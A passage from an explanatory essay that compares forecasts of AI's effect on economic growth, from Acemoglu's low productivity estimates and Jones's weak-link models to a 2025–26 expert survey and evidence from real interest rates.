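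The calculation assumes that wear is far below 30 percent a year, which is doubtful for computer chips. If 20 percent of the digital workers and 5 percent of other capital wore out each year, growth at $15,000 would be about 15 percent instead of 30. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain and machines that can do physical work. But it holds the price of hardware constant, and cheaper chips would push growth back up.

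The third argument is that a rapid burst of automation could pass the threshold without any lasting acceleration. An economy that became ten times as large in eight years would have grown by 33 percent a year, even if it then stopped growing.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth from AI. They think regulation could prevent such growth, but would probably require lasting coordination between countries, despite strong incentives to use AI and falling training costs. They complain that many of the other objections come without an estimate of how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Because that figure covers both steps, they must think explosive growth is more likely than that if widespread automation happens. For example, if widespread automation had an 80 percent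 chance, explosive growth would have about a 63 percent chance once automation arrived.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how likely each feedback loop is to keep AI progress accelerating once AI does all the work in that loop.

| Feedback loop | Returns | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance together with the loops above |
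|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip design | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production by robots | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

A return of 4 would normally justify more confidence than 65 percent, but some experts think chips are close to the limits of the present technology. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough on its own would be 96.5 percent. The estimate for all three together is lower because a single problem could weaken every loop. For instance, extra intelligence might help little with research.

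The 90 percent is not an update of Davidson's 30 percent from 2021, because it refers to AI progress rather than world output, assumes full automation, and leaves out regulation and every other human constraint.

### Estimates for the next ten years

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. As Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report it, AI will add only around 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, explain that Acemoglu combines evidence on which tasks AI can affect with estimates of how much it saves on them. In its simplest form the calculation is

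gain in TFP = (share of costs in the affected tasks) × (average saving on those tasks)

If firms can profitably use AI in tasks that make up 5 percent of costs, and AI makes those tasks 14 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.7 percent, or 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. GDP rises somewhat more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes the midpoint of Acemoglu's GDP estimates as 1.25 percent over the decade, or 0.12 percent a year.

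Both factors are open to dispute. Most of the evidence on savings comes from easy tasks, and Acemoglu expects the savings to shrink as AI moves on to harder ones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use estimates of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with additional software to estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how many tasks firms can profitably automate and how quickly. If the affected tasks made up 20 percent of costs and AI saved 35 percent on them, for instance, the gain would be 0.7 points a year, which is near the low end of that range and ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

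Other forecasts are higher. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that this literature still relies mainly on models because large-scale use of AI began too recently to show up clearly in output.

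None of these figures contradicts the conditions for an explosion. In the formula above, AI affects a fixed set of tasks and doesn't speed up research. Even if AI did those 5 percent of tasks at no cost, TFP would rise only once, by about 5 percent. Aghion and Bunel expect their gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most economists who study AI's effects do not consider AI that improves itself. Acemoglu could therefore be right about the next decade and Davidson about the century if AI's abilities spread well beyond the tasks in Acemoglu's calculation.

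### Jones between the two camps

Jones takes full automation seriously but expects any acceleration in growth to be a long time coming. In his 2026 essay he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In his February slides he writes that growth could "explode — but slowly!", and Jones and Tonetti draw the same conclusion from their simulations.

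He also leaves open a second scenario, business as usual. Electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed, and AI may be the next technology to do so. On that reading, steady growth in the past shows that the economy needs a constant supply of great inventions to keep growing at 2 percent.

Summaries of the essay differ on how much automating cognitive work would add to GDP. Conversable Economist gives 19 percent, while Thinking Aides' *The Compounding Fail* gives roughly 50 percent over a decade. The two summaries probably describe different drafts, because Jones's formula for infinite productivity yields 19 percent when the elasticity between tasks is 0.3 and 50 percent when it is 0.5. Spread over ten years, the gain would add 1.8 or 4.1 percentage points a year to growth and then end. Even 1.8 points is about 25 times Acemoglu's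 estimate.

Weak links also make the economy more vulnerable, which Jones considers a reason to worry about misuse of AI before the large gains arrive. If a set of tasks accounts for 5 percent of GDP and its elasticity of substitution with other tasks is 0.3, doubling its output raises GDP by 1.8 percent, but halving that output lowers GDP by 7.6 percent. An attack on the financial system could therefore do more harm than a comparable improvement would do good.

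### What forecasters expect from very capable AI

In the most detailed survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of American growth both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

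In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Across all scenarios, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 2.5 percent a year. The next table shows what each group expected if the rapid scenario came true.

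| Growth a year in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress | Economists | Superforecasters | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Median 10th to 90th percentile | 1–7% | 1–7% | 2.3–9.3% | 2.5–7.1% |

Every group's median is far below 30 percent, but some individuals forecast much higher growth. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), one of the superforecasters reports forecasting growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output more than 250-fold.

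The economists also expect workers to receive 45 percent of national income in 2050, even after rapid progress, compared with about 55 percent in 2025. That share tends to zero in the models of full automation, so the economists evidently assume people will still do a good deal of essential work. An extra percentage point of annual growth for 20 years makes output about 22 percent larger. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, gives the same gain when productivity becomes infinite in tasks worth 37 percent of GDP.

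A forecast of 3.5 percent therefore fits a world in which machines take over a large minority of tasks. It fits less well with robots that can do nearly everything, unless firms adopt them very slowly. Slow adoption was the reason the economists gave most often, citing the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the survey, reports that some also doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

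The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for this changed the results little. In the survey's scenario, AI also surpasses people at "most" tasks, which in weak-link models would produce a one-time gain rather than the explosion that could follow if it surpassed them at all tasks.

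Earlier surveys asked less directly about advanced AI. In one that Davidson examined, experts expected output per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90 percent chance that growth would stay below 5 percent. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and nobody had told them about the long growth acceleration before 1900 or asked them about AI. When Karger and colleagues described very capable AI, most growth forecasts still stayed in single digits.

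### What the disagreement is about

Cunningham thinks forecasters broadly agree on the economics but disagree about how capable AI will become. Coey attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint and AI optimists do not.

The survey supports Coey more than Cunningham. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

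| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth for a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.2% |
| The pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree considerably about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them put the probability at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter at 20 percent or more. But because most expect AI to change growth by only a percentage point or so, this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts. It would matter more in a group with many people who expect an explosion, since their forecasts would depend heavily on whether the AI arrives. The figures in the table are for 2030, when even very capable AI would have had little time to spread, but Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about long-run outcomes.

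In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts about AI and found that most people had underestimated its progress. The economists' own answers indicate that correcting this mistake would not change their growth forecasts much. If they became certain of rapid AI progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. For growth to reach 30 percent, they would also have to be wrong about how such AI affects the economy, which Todd's scoring cannot show.

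Many economists justified predictions of modest growth by appealing to historical averages. This argument is weaker because relying on past experience may also have led AI forecasters to underestimate progress. But AI was already improving quickly before those forecasts were made, whereas growth has stayed near 2 percent, so the recent data still favour the economists.

### What interest rates can reveal

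Surveys ask people for opinions, while financial markets show what investors will risk money on. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of explosive growth should already be visible in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can demand more. The earlier condition for a saver who plans ahead, turned round, is

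real interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption

where a high η again means reluctance to save for a richer future. If impatience is 1 percent a year and η is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. A high rate would thus show that investors expect something drastic without showing whether they expect riches or ruin.

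Share prices are a poorer guide because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and the threat of human extinction lowers the value of every share.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with survey data on expected inflation in 89 countries. This is good evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but applying it to 30 percent growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

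In the 2023 post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

A third possibility follows from how uncertainty affects bond prices. If output explodes, people will be so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them, so nearly all of a bond's value comes from the futures in which output does not explode. Suppose that growth either stays at 2 percent or jumps to 30 percent after ten years. With the same impatience and η as before, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

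| Chance that 30% growth begins in ten years | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate on a 30-year bond | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 10.4% | 19.2% |

A 10 percent chance of an explosion adds only about a third of a percentage point to interest rates, which government borrowing or a shift in saving habits could easily hide. We can therefore infer from low rates that investors aren't confident of an explosion soon. Low rates are compatible with the 14 percent chance that economists give to rapid AI progress, and they are almost no evidence for or against Davidson's probability for the whole century.

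Real interest rates might even fall. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better goods. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in 20 years, people may want to save more. This would lower rates only if better goods raised the value of an extra dollar faster than growing wealth reduced it. That seems unlikely for television, Decker's example, but more plausible for a treatment that gives people decades of extra life.

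The formula also assumes that savers share in the growth. Someone who owns little capital and expects a robot to take their job should expect to consume less in future, and so has reason to save now. If many workers thought this way, their saving would hold interest rates down even while they expected output to grow very fast. But companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up, whether or not the data centres ever pay for themselves.
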